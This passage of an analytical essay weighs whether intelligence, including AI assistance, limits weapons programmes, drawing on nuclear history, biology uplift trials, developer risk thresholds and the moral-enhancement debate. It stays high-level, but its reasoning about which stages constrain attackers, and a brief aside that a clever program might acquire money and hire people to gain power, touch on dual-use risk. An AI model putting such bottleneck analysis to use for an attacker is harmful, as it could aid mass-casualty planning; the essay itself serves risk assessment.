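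The effect of extra cognitive capacity also depends on what a project already has. With the elasticity still at 0.5, a programme might have plenty of scientists but only a tenth as much of everything else. Ten times the cognitive capacity would raise its output by about 9 per cent, while doubling the other inputs would raise it by 83 per cent. If cognitive capacity is the scarce input instead, at a tenth of the others, raising it tenfold multiplies output by five and a half. Wartime Britain after 1941 was more like the first case, because it had the ideas but no factories to spare. The situation in early 1940, before Frisch and Peierls had done their calculation, was more like the second.

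Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, cites estimates of the elasticity for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, with a median of about 0.5. He also notes that a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. The estimates come from differences between the people on research teams, so they are only indirect evidence about machines and even weaker evidence about secret weapons programmes.

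In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the AI researcher Kording and the economist Marinescu separate intelligence from physical work across the whole economy. They argue that once intelligence has made people's use of physical equipment as efficient as possible, more of it adds nothing. But this follows from their assumption that the two inputs are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, and they take their estimate of that elasticity from studies of machinery and labour in manufacturing. Some of their evidence also concerns a different kind of intelligence. They cite a study of gifted children that rejected two future Nobel laureates because their IQs were too low. This shows that IQ is a poor guide to who will make discoveries, but it is little evidence of what a laboratory could do with ten times the thinking.

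Jones shows that the gain from intelligence depends on how many tasks it can take over. In one of his examples, with an elasticity of 0.5, machines account for a third of a research budget. Making them infinitely good at the tasks they already do would speed up research by a factor of only 2.25. If they also took over a quarter of the tasks that people do, the limit would rise to 4, and if they took over nine-tenths, it would rise to 225. A machine that is good at nearly every task can therefore speed up a project more than one that is superb at a few.

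### When every stage has to work

A weapons project can also fail completely, which a formula for the amount of output doesn't capture well. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, describes production as a series of tasks in which a mistake in any one can ruin the product, as the failure of rubber O-ring seals destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, a worker's skill is the average share of the product's value that survives their task, and multiplying the workers' shares together gives the share that survives the whole process. Over twenty tasks, workers who each preserve 99 per cent of the value deliver 82 per cent of it, while workers who each preserve 95 per cent deliver 36 per cent.

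Kremer also assumes that a firm can't replace one good worker with two mediocre ones in the same task. On this view, a small general improvement in ability matters a great deal, because the gains multiply across tasks. Improving at one task also helps most when the other tasks are already done well. Doubling the chance of success at one stage raises a strong project's overall chance from 40 to 80 per cent, but a weak project's only from 1 to 2 per cent.

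Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, use a similar chain to ask who is most likely to release a dangerous organism. They assume that an attacker must complete several independent steps, and that a few potential attackers are far more powerful than the rest. Under these assumptions, the most likely source is a powerful attacker, even though weak ones are much more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weak attackers can quickly become the more likely source. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits attackers the most.

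Suppose a hypothetical project has five stages, and its chances of getting through them are 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Change | Chances at the five stages | Chance of overall success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.8% |
| Perfect the third stage | 0.9, 0.9, 1, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.6% |
| Improve the last three stages | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 | 5.8% |
| Perfect the last stage | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 1 | 8.1% |

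Perfecting the third stage only doubles the chance of success, while moderately improving three stages raises it sevenfold, and perfecting the hardest stage alone raises it even more. The effect of extra intelligence therefore depends greatly on how many stages it improves and which ones. If the hardest stage is getting fissile material, even excellent help with physics will do little for a terrorist group.

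Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. Suppose the project notices each failure and can make ten independent attempts at every stage. Its chance of success rises from 0.8 per cent to about 58 per cent without anyone becoming more skilful. A state with money, territory and time can work this way, but a group hiding from the police usually can't. Ten attempts help much less if they all fail for the same reason. And if a frightened scientist tells a dictator that a failed attempt succeeded, the project may never make another.

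### Germany's physicists

Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War suggests that leading scientists are not enough. The country had Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, and Otto Hahn, whose laboratory had discovered fission. Its army set up a nuclear research office in 1939, but by the end of the war Germany didn't even have a working reactor. Historians have blamed scientific mistakes, decisions made in 1942 and a lack of industry.

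The best evidence that German scientists made a scientific mistake comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where British intelligence secretly recorded ten of them after their capture. When they heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, Heisenberg at first refused to believe it. In explaining that night how a bomb would work, he greatly overestimated how much uranium it would need. About a week later, he gave his colleagues a lecture that was much more accurate.

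Historians still disagree about how well Heisenberg understood the bomb during the war. Paul Lawrence Rose thought that he had misunderstood it from the start, while Thomas Powers thought that he had understood it and held back. The recordings perhaps fit best with a third explanation, that he had never worked seriously on the question. In any case, he corrected his mistake within about a week of learning that a bomb had worked, but building an enrichment plant like the one at Oak Ridge would have taken much longer.

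The German army reviewed its nuclear research in the winter of 1941–42, concluded that the work would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war, and handed it over to civilian research bodies. Heisenberg and others briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, in June 1942. Speer wrote in his memoirs that the physicists later told him to expect nothing for three or four years, and that he then gave up on a bomb.

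That was a reasonable decision given what the Germans knew. Like Wellerstein, the historian Mark Walker thinks they were not far behind the Americans at the beginning of 1942, and that their lack of industrial production separated the two efforts. About thirty-one months passed between Roosevelt's approval of the full American effort and the first test. At the same speed, a German project approved in June 1942 would have produced a bomb in January 1945, about four months before Germany surrendered. It would almost certainly have taken longer, because Germany had a smaller economy and was under Allied bombing.

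German industry could still produce one very expensive new weapon, the V-2 rocket. Its historian Michael Neufeld put the cost at about $500 million, roughly a quarter of the Manhattan Project's. Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb therefore reflected its leaders' choices as well as industrial limits. The scientific mistakes mattered too, because better physics might have led to a more confident proposal and an earlier decision, perhaps in 1940. By mid-1942, however, Germany had neither the time nor the plants to make a bomb, even if its scientists had corrected those mistakes.

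### The Soviet Union's stolen design

The Soviet Union is a good test of what information can replace because its spies obtained so much of it. They sent Moscow news of the British work in 1941 and, by the summer of 1945, a detailed description of the American bomb from Fuchs. According to *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway's history of the Soviet project, the early reports achieved little by themselves because Soviet officials suspected a trick and the country was fighting for survival. Stalin approved a small programme during the war and ordered an all-out effort only after Hiroshima.

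The first Soviet test followed four years later, in August 1949. Soviet scientists had the American design throughout, so a lack of design knowledge can't have set the pace. Holloway, like Wellerstein, considers uranium the main constraint. The Soviet Union had mined hardly any, and the scientists could not run their reactors until they had enough. At the end of the war, Soviet teams found a stock of uranium in Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, reportedly said that this saved about a year.

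Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could still have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, so spying saved it roughly two years. The next Soviet design supports his estimate. Soviet physicists had their own ideas, but political leaders insisted on copying the American bomb first because they knew it worked. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design, which was lighter and more powerful than the copy.

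Two years is a substantial gain from a few thousand pages of documents, and it came at a politically important time. But these were some of the most valuable secrets ever stolen, and they went to very good physicists whose government could put prisoners to work in mines and on building sites. Even so, they probably shortened the project by only about a third. A state with weaker scientists might have gained more, because it could not have managed without the information, or less, because it could not have checked or used it. Pakistan's experience with a foreign design suggests it would have gained less.

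The espionage also saved the Soviet Union from exploring dead ends. Because Soviet managers knew that at least some of the American methods for making fissile material had worked, they could use scarce labour and electricity more carefully. Knowledge replaced some industrial effort in this case, though it didn't produce any uranium.

### Iran since June 2025

In June 2025, Israel tried to destroy both kinds of input by bombing Iran's nuclear plants and killing more than a dozen of its nuclear scientists. The United States joined the attack on the plants nine days after it began. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, told the Associated Press that the scientists' deaths would make it "almost" impossible for Iran to build a weapon with whatever had survived.

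But Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told CBS that month that Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. He called Iran a very sophisticated country in nuclear technology and added, "You cannot undo the knowledge that you have." The Pentagon estimated that the attack had set the programme back by up to two years. Zarka and Grossi may both have been right, since Zarka was talking about building a weapon and Grossi about restarting part of the production of material.

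A large programme spreads its knowledge among many people. Iran had been enriching uranium for nearly two decades and had trained thousands of engineers, who still had their records and textbooks and could teach others. If, as Israel claimed, the men it killed were the ones with experience of weapons work, they were harder to replace, and Iran lost some of the tacit knowledge that Dennis and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley write about. Dennis's phrase "show slower" seems about right for that loss.

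Killing a single leader had earlier done little visible damage. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the most prominent figure in Iran's past weapons research, was assassinated in November 2020, almost certainly by Israel. Within five months Iran was enriching uranium to a higher level than ever before. But Fakhrizadeh did not run the enrichment plants, so the increase is better evidence of how the government reacted than of how his death affected the work he had led.

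Enrichment plants are easier to destroy than knowledge and harder to rebuild in secret. Their advantage over people, for the owner, is that the enriched uranium they produce outlasts them. If Iran kept its stock, it still has the result of years of enrichment, even where the machines were destroyed. If not, its surviving engineers would have to start again while two air forces watched.

Nobody outside Iran seems to know which is true, because inspectors are still shut out after the second war, which began in February 2026. Iran is not known to have built a weapon, but we can't infer from this whether losing scientists or losing plants has held it back more, because it lost both in the same fortnight and may also be held back by fear of another attack.

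### Finding a way that needs less

The two formulas leave out the best argument for intelligence, which is that it can change which inputs are needed. A clever team may find a method that needs a smaller plant or skips a stage. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about the benefits of AI, Amodei writes that intelligence is "initially heavily bottlenecked" but increasingly finds ways around the other factors. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. Adding thinkers who have no equipment helps little, just as hiring more pilots does little for an air force that has run out of planes.

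Amodei gives five limits on what extra intelligence can achieve:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Experiments take time, and many have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but too few results to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- People get in the way, through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
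- Physical laws set absolute limits.

He wrote the list with medicine and economic growth in mind, but most of it applies to weapons. Construction takes time, and a programme that can't test its weapon openly will lack data. The spread of a disease depends on weather and human behaviour, which nobody can predict well. The need for fissile material comes from physical law. The fourth limit works differently, because someone planning a massacre doesn't care about rules for clinical trials but still has to get past guards, suppliers and the police, who are trying to stop him.

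Amodei thinks returns to intelligence are high in basic biology. He claims that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress, and that such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that they depend more on skill than on luck. Some could have come much earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another twenty-five years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

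The long delay before anybody recognised fission is an even better example, since experiments were already producing it. Repeated success is weaker evidence. Merton described the Matthew effect, in which famous scientists get more credit, money and good students than equally able colleagues, so some scientists who make several discoveries may have had better laboratories. Faster discovery in biology would speed up the development of both useful and dangerous tools, but it wouldn't show that anybody could turn them into a weapon.

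Uranium enrichment is the clearest case in which better design reduced the amount of industry needed. American engineers worked on centrifuges during the Second World War but gave up on them. Soviet engineers, working with captured Germans and Austrians, developed a practical machine in the 1950s. Countries could then enrich uranium in far smaller plants than the one at Oak Ridge, and the small teams Kemp studied took about two years to get a centrifuge working. On this evidence, intelligence can replace little industry during any one project, but considerably more over a few decades.

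Ingenuity did not remove the need for uranium, however, and in eighty years of research, well-funded laboratories have produced no nuclear weapon that works without fissile material. Greater intelligence would find more of the physically possible routes to a weapon, and find them sooner, but it could not make an impossible route possible. Which routes are possible is much less settled for biological weapons, so the argument that ingenuity can replace other inputs is stronger there.

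### When the other inputs grow as well

Both formulas hold everything else fixed while intelligence rises. In a Forethought essay on the intelligence explosion, the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse question that assumption. They argue that AI could speed up research enough to bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Challenges would then arrive in quick succession, including new weapons of mass destruction. They also discuss an industrial explosion, in which machines build factories that make more machines.

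Under those conditions K would grow along with C. At an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the cognitive capacity multiplies output by 1.8 if nothing else changes, and by 5.7 if the other inputs also grow fourfold. The size of the effect would then depend mostly on how fast factories, laboratories and robots can multiply. Kording and Marinescu give some reason to expect these to lag behind cognitive capacity. By their figures, the cost of a given AI task halves about every six months, while the average price of an industrial robot took thirty years to fall by four-fifths. MacAskill and Moorhouse would answer that robot prices fell slowly because humans did the engineering, and that they may fall faster once machines do it.

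Their argument also concerns different weapons, because a century of progress would matter less for the atomic bomb, which people already know how to build, than for weapons nobody has thought of. The history of the bomb suggests that thinking is most often the main limit when a weapon is being invented, so faster research would speed up the stage where intelligence has mattered most. The first users would probably be the states and companies that owned the machines, because they would also own the factories.

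The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw the opposite lesson in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue, as Muthukrishna and Henrich would, that people gained power mainly from tools and accumulated knowledge, while their brains hardly changed. Their argument implies that a government can make a very capable system much less dangerous by limiting what it may control.

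Intelligence can help people get power. A clever prisoner may persuade a guard to help him, and a clever program might earn money and hire people to do what it can't. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between intelligence and power still matters, because each of these steps takes time and needs somebody's cooperation, and somebody may notice. These obstacles give the most protection where the missing input is rare and guarded, like fissile material. They give less in biology, where thousands of ordinary laboratories already have much of the equipment and a malicious person may work in one of them.

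## What tests of AI assistance show

AI systems can raise people's cognitive capacity while leaving most other inputs unchanged. A chatbot provides explanations and advice, but no uranium, equipment or experienced colleagues. Researchers can give this help to one group of people, withhold it from another, and compare what the two groups manage to do. They call the increase in what people can do with the help "uplift".

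If the group with AI gets much further than the group without it, a lack of knowledge or thinking was probably holding people back. A small difference is harder to interpret, because either people lacked something else or the AI gave poor help. The best-known tests are about biology and use harmless tasks or hypothetical plans.

### Plans and answers on a screen

In January 2024 Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND, an American research institute, published a study in which small teams planned an imaginary biological attack. Some teams had the internet and a chatbot, and others had only the internet. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Like the Nth Country Experiment, the study ended with plans on paper. It is now mainly of historical interest, because the chatbots are long out of date and some participants struggled to get them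 to answer.

Later tests of computer-based tasks found much larger effects. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to thirteen hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.6 to 6.9). The AI systems often did better alone than the novices using them, so the novices were not using the systems' full ability.

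Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports results from a test of 322 questions about solving problems in virology laboratories. Leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, and the latest models on their own scored between 55 and 61 per cent. These scores do not show that a beginner with a chatbot is a better virologist than the experts, because the test does not measure skill at the laboratory bench. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in such tests are no longer informative, although recent models have improved most on difficult tasks that may matter more for real risks.

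At least one company, Reflection, has run a human trial with a 2026 model. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning exercise that tested whether the new model helped novices more than Kimi K3, an existing model that anyone can download. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says that, because there were few participants and one unusual result, it can conclude only that neither model gives novices material help. Such a small sample is a better reason to draw no conclusion at all. A comparison between two models also can't show how much more either one helps than the internet alone. Reflection's laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

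### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025 and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They had thirty-nine four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that represented parts of the work of producing a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques. All could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged their work didn't know who had used AI.

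The researchers had decided in advance to measure how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The results showed some signs that AI helped. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and on one of them it succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

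That interval is consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit. Suppose a novice has a 30 per cent chance of completing each of three independent tasks, and AI has the same effect on all of them.

| Effect of AI on each task | Chance at one task | Chance at all three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplied by 0.74 | 22% | 1.1% |
| No effect | 30% | 2.7% |
| Multiplied by 1.42 | 43% | 7.7% |
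| Multiplied by 2.62 | 79% | 49% |

The last column multiplies small gains across stages, as in the chain model. It probably exaggerates the overall gain, because the pooled analysis gives a factor of only 1.32 for the whole core sequence, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. People who are good at one task tend to be good at the next, so the tasks were not independent.

The trial was less sensitive than its designers had intended. They had assumed that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would complete the sequence, and outside forecasters had expected 12 and 27 per cent. So few participants completed it that the researchers calculate they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, says the result gives some confidence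 that there was no large effect. I think that is fair for the models of mid-2025, but the result doesn't show that they had no effect.

The researchers also examined whether participants' own ability mattered, but only for the one task that enough people completed. In the internet group, people who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed. The pattern in the AI group was similar but not statistically significant, and there was no sign that AI helped weaker reasoners more than stronger ones. Reasoning ability did help beginners, but this result comes from a single task and mostly from university students.

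In one respect, the trial's conditions favoured finding a benefit from AI. The organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Even if AI had helped a great deal under these conditions, it might have helped someone without a laboratory less. Because everyone had the materials and equipment, a lack of them can't explain why so few people finished. The remaining possible explanations are practical skill, time and the quality of the advice.

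An earlier pilot suggests the same but adds little evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a trial with no more than ten employees of the Los Alamos laboratory who had never done such work. The researchers think skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for untrained people, but the trial was too small to establish this. A review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The contrast between Zhang's result and the laboratory trial supports this, although answering a question correctly and finishing weeks of work are very different measures of success.

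### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Many people took the laboratory trial as proof that tacit knowledge is a strong barrier, and the participants' opinions gave that view some support. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

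Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another explanation in the trial's records. One task included a decision that people could make on a computer, before any bench work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having got this right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had gone on to use an approach that could have worked. Twelve succeeded at the manual work, which is 21 per cent of the 56 but 41 per cent of the 29.

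The true rate for the whole group may be lower than 41 per cent, because the people who made the right decision may also have been more careful in the lab. But the reanalysis shows that many participants failed at a reasoning problem, which the AI was supposed to help them with. The AI systems often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. The researchers expect a repeat of the trial to find more uplift. That is plausible, but we won't know how much difference the better advice would make until somebody runs the trial again.

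### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They think a language model can put into words most of what a determined person needs to succeed at a technical project. They cite, among other examples, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024 and judged the guidance accurate. Their examples show that people sometimes overestimate how much training a task needs. But one man's success is little evidence of how many others tried and failed, and someone with accurate guidance still has work to do before finishing a project.

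Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) make a more careful version of the argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They say "tacit knowledge" lumps together routine laboratory skills, which people can learn in weeks or months, and expert judgement, which takes years. They consider only expert judgement a lasting barrier, and think an attacker might not need it. Olvera replies in effect, in *Tacit Knowledge*, that even laboratory skills come from working beside a mentor, and that AI systems don't learn them from text.

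The laboratory trial offers evidence for both sides. Experts had expected one of the tasks to be hard without a mentor, yet 55 per cent of the participants who had only the internet completed it, which supports Jia and colleagues. But more than nine in ten participants did not complete the core sequence in eight weeks, even with everything provided.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the strongest case on the other side in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article for a Georgetown University journal. She says that since the 1980s people have expected each new biological technology to make expertise unnecessary. She thinks they overrate explicit knowledge, which can be written down, and look only at the earliest stage of a weapons programme. A programme must also complete several later stages, each with its own specialists, and fit the results together.

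Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the example of a plant in Kazakhstan that was supposed to produce a weapon designed at another Soviet institute. The plant's staff had samples and extensive written instructions, but they couldn't make the weapon until some of its designers came to work with them. It took five years, partly because the staff had to adapt the method to the new site. She also argues that beginners can't tell when an AI system is wrong. The reanalysis of the trial supports this for 2025, since many participants acted on bad advice. This problem becomes less serious as the advice improves, but the Soviet plant needed help from the people who wrote its instructions even though the instructions were good.

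The two sides are partly discussing different projects. Brent and McKelvey consider a determined individual who needs something to work once, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws mostly on programmes meant to supply armies. A lone attacker could skip some of what an army requires, but would have to do the rest without help.

A better trial could narrow the disagreement. Novices would each complete a whole harmless project, some with a current AI system, some with an experienced human coach and some with only the internet, and all would move to a different laboratory partway through. If Brent and McKelvey are right, novices with AI should do nearly as well as those with a coach. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, AI should help with single tasks, but most of its advantage should disappear when novices have to combine tasks or adapt to the new laboratory.

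Without such a design, both sides can explain almost any result. If AI doesn't help, Brent and McKelvey can say that the next model will, and if it does, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley can say that the trial covered only the easy part. Even a trial with this design would not reproduce a secret programme with frightened staff, so it would test her view of skill more thoroughly than her view of organisation.

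### What developers' thresholds assume

AI companies have to decide how to release their models while this question is still open. They set thresholds of dangerous capability and add safeguards when a model may have reached one. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

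Each threshold rests on an assumption about what is scarce. CB-1 matters most if some people who want a known weapon could get the materials and equipment and lack mainly the expertise. If they would still need a skilled team, a model could pass the threshold and change little. CB-2 rests on the assumption that the need for original research limits the development of new weapons, so even people with laboratories and trained staff might gain from a sufficiently capable model. That is closer to the situation in early 1940, before Frisch and Peierls had done their calculation.

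A company may also decide that a model has reached a threshold because it can't rule out the danger. According to the Hindustan Times article, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. A disappointing test can leave that doubt in place. The laboratory trial's main result was no improvement, but its pooled estimate still allowed for more than a doubling of success at a typical task. Precautions make sense when a mistake could do so much harm, but they reflect how much doubt a company will accept, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence that the model can do what the company fears.

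Hong and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as evidence that governments and companies regard AI-assisted biological attacks as one of the most important emerging risks to study, and that researchers still know little about whether high test scores lead to better work in physical laboratories.

### From a test score to an estimate of risk

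Even if a trial did find a clear benefit, someone would still have to estimate how much more likely an attack had become. Righetti (2025) sets out a way to do this in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for the research organisation GovAI. He considers only individuals or very small groups who might try to start an epidemic. He starts with the number of people at each level of training, then estimates what share could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die.

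Righetti then supposes that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to do the laboratory work and helps people produce satisfactory plans. If no new safeguards are added, his estimates change as follows, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People able to do it | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Chance of such an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
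| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The number of able people rises elevenfold but the risk only about sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that people who gain the ability are less likely to try than those who already had it. In his baseline, someone with a doctorate in laboratory biology is ten times as likely to attempt an attack in a given year as a science graduate. Amodei, by contrast, suspects that ability and the wish to kill rarely go together. Both could be right, since a biologist may be less likely to want a massacre but much more likely to think of using a virus for one. If the effect Amodei suspects were stronger, the risk would rise more than elevenfold. Laboratory trials can't measure which effect is stronger, because that depends on what a few people in every million want.

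The ranges are so wide that the top of the range for the risk before AI help is higher than the central estimate after it. The increase could still be real, because both estimates depend on the same uncertain assumptions, so some of the uncertainty cancels out when we compare them. The model is better for estimating how much a given capability would multiply the risk than for estimating how large the risk is.

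The 2025 trial, which Righetti co-wrote, can't directly supply the missing number. A rough calculation from its raw counts gives a plausible range for AI's effect on the completion rate, from a fall of ten percentage points to a rise of seven, so the models of that time probably fell short of the ten-point rise in his threshold. But 6.6 per cent of the trial's internet group completed the core sequence, while Righetti assumes that only about 1 per cent of science graduates could make a virus in a laboratory. The trial used simpler tasks and supplied everything, so someone has to judge how much its percentages would shrink in real conditions. It also didn't test planning, the other half of his threshold.

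These judgements can decide whether an AI model counts as dangerous. Righetti values the 12,000 additional expected deaths a year at about $100 billion, the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed his risk model, and their median estimates implied an increase of 6,000, from 2,000 expected deaths a year to 8,000. At the same value per life, that is about $50 billion, so the same test result would leave the AI model below OpenAI's threshold.

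## Would raising intelligence raise the danger?

Trials of AI assistance measure what a few people can do with it over several weeks. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu considered what would happen if people in general became more intelligent through cognitive enhancement, which uses drugs, implants or genetic changes to improve memory or reasoning. They argued that this could help somebody destroy humanity unless people also became morally better.

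The Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* quotes a warning that traditional ways of improving people's minds, such as education, might soon enable a "single satanic character" to wipe out all life on Earth. Eighteen years later, there is no sign that any individual has that power.

### The argument and its premises

Slightly rearranged, the argument runs as follows:

1. Doing great harm is easier than doing an equal amount of good.
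2. Advances in science put the means of great harm within reach of ever more people, including small groups and individuals.
3. Cognitive enhancement speeds up science. (This premise assumes that intelligence is the binding constraint.)
4. In a large population, a few people will always want to do great harm.
5. Cognitive enhancement is therefore dangerous, unless people's moral character improves as well.

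Smarter scientists would speed up science much only if a shortage of thinking were holding it back. Premise 2 extends this assumption to weapons, because science helps a small group only if it can supply what the group lacks. That may be true of biological weapons, but it describes nuclear weapons poorly, since bomb projects have taken longer since 1970 even though science has advanced greatly. Persson and Savulescu's example of nuclear terrorism assumes that the terrorists already have plutonium, the hardest thing for them to get.

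The bioethicist John Harris took Persson and Savulescu to be saying that science does more harm than good. In their reply, *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they point out that they had called scientific progress worse only "in one respect" and had not weighed this against its benefits. They have since come to suspect that technological progress became bad overall in the middle of the last century, when it first gave people the means to destroy the world, and that it will stay bad until people can handle those means responsibly.

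### Is harm easier than good?

Harris called premise 1 "manifestly absurd". One of his counterexamples was the eradication of smallpox, which saves lives permanently. Persson and Savulescu answer that the eradication campaign took ten years and had to reach every country, however badly governed. They compare a human life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes a single card. Most people could kill somebody on an ordinary day, but they can save a life only when somebody is in danger and they are able to help.

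They are right about the opportunities, but less convincing about the amounts. They say a killer takes away all the good in the victim's future, while a rescuer supplies only one of the many things a person needs to go on living, and so can't claim credit for all of that good. But they also define a benefit as making people better off than they would otherwise have been. By that definition, someone who pulls a drowning woman from a river gives her the rest of her life, which is what a murderer would take from her.

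Premise 1 could be true of killing in general and still be a poor guide to mass-casualty weapons. Ordinary killing is easy, and societies restrain it with laws and security measures, whereas building nuclear weapons has taken even well-funded states years.

Harris also objected to premise 4, because incompetent people with such weapons are dangerous too, not just wicked ones. Persson and Savulescu agree, and say they concentrated on wickedness because they were arguing for moral enhancement. This weakens their case, since better thinking would directly reduce mistakes. Cleverer scientists might have predicted the size of the explosion in the 1954 nuclear test, and a more careful staff might have prevented the release of anthrax at Sverdlovsk. Cognitive enhancement could therefore make deliberate attacks more likely and accidents less likely.

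### Improving moral character too

Persson and Savulescu want researchers to look for biological ways of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice. Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, objected that developing such treatments would require much more science, and that cognitive enhancement might be needed to speed it up. She called the result "damned if you do, damned if you don't", because research adds to the knowledge that could destroy humanity, but stopping it means giving up the proposed remedy. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, similarly argue that Persson and Savulescu's proposal threatens the development of moral enhancement itself.

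In 2008 Persson and Savulescu said there was a reason not to support cognitive enhancement in the foreseeable future. By 2011 they were asking why people couldn't have both cognitive and moral enhancement, with some of the faster research going towards the moral kind. *The current debate*, published later, finds that their direct reply to Fenton left this objection unanswered, and proposes enhancing cognition and morality together.

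Whether pursuing both cognitive and moral enhancement is safer depends on how much sooner moral enhancement would arrive and how much the danger would grow in the meantime. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.5 per cent a year and moral enhancement is sixty years away. The total risk before it arrives is about 26 per cent. If cognitive enhancement cut the wait to thirty years but doubled the yearly risk, the total would stay about the same. With the same thirty-year wait, the total would fall to 19 per cent if the yearly risk rose only to 0.7 per cent, and would rise to 36 per cent if the yearly risk tripled. Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth, so Fenton's dilemma is real but does not necessarily rule out the proposal.

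Fenton also thought Persson and Savulescu undervalued the benefits of science. They had compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain, which it would be "almost crazy" to enter. Fenton replied that the gain is small only for people who already live well, not for those who struggle with disease, disability or failed crops. She added that refusing enhancement could itself endanger humanity, for example if cleverer scientists were needed to deal with climate change. Persson and Savulescu answered that even a slight risk of a major catastrophe deserves special weight. That is reasonable, but it applies equally to the catastrophes that science might prevent.

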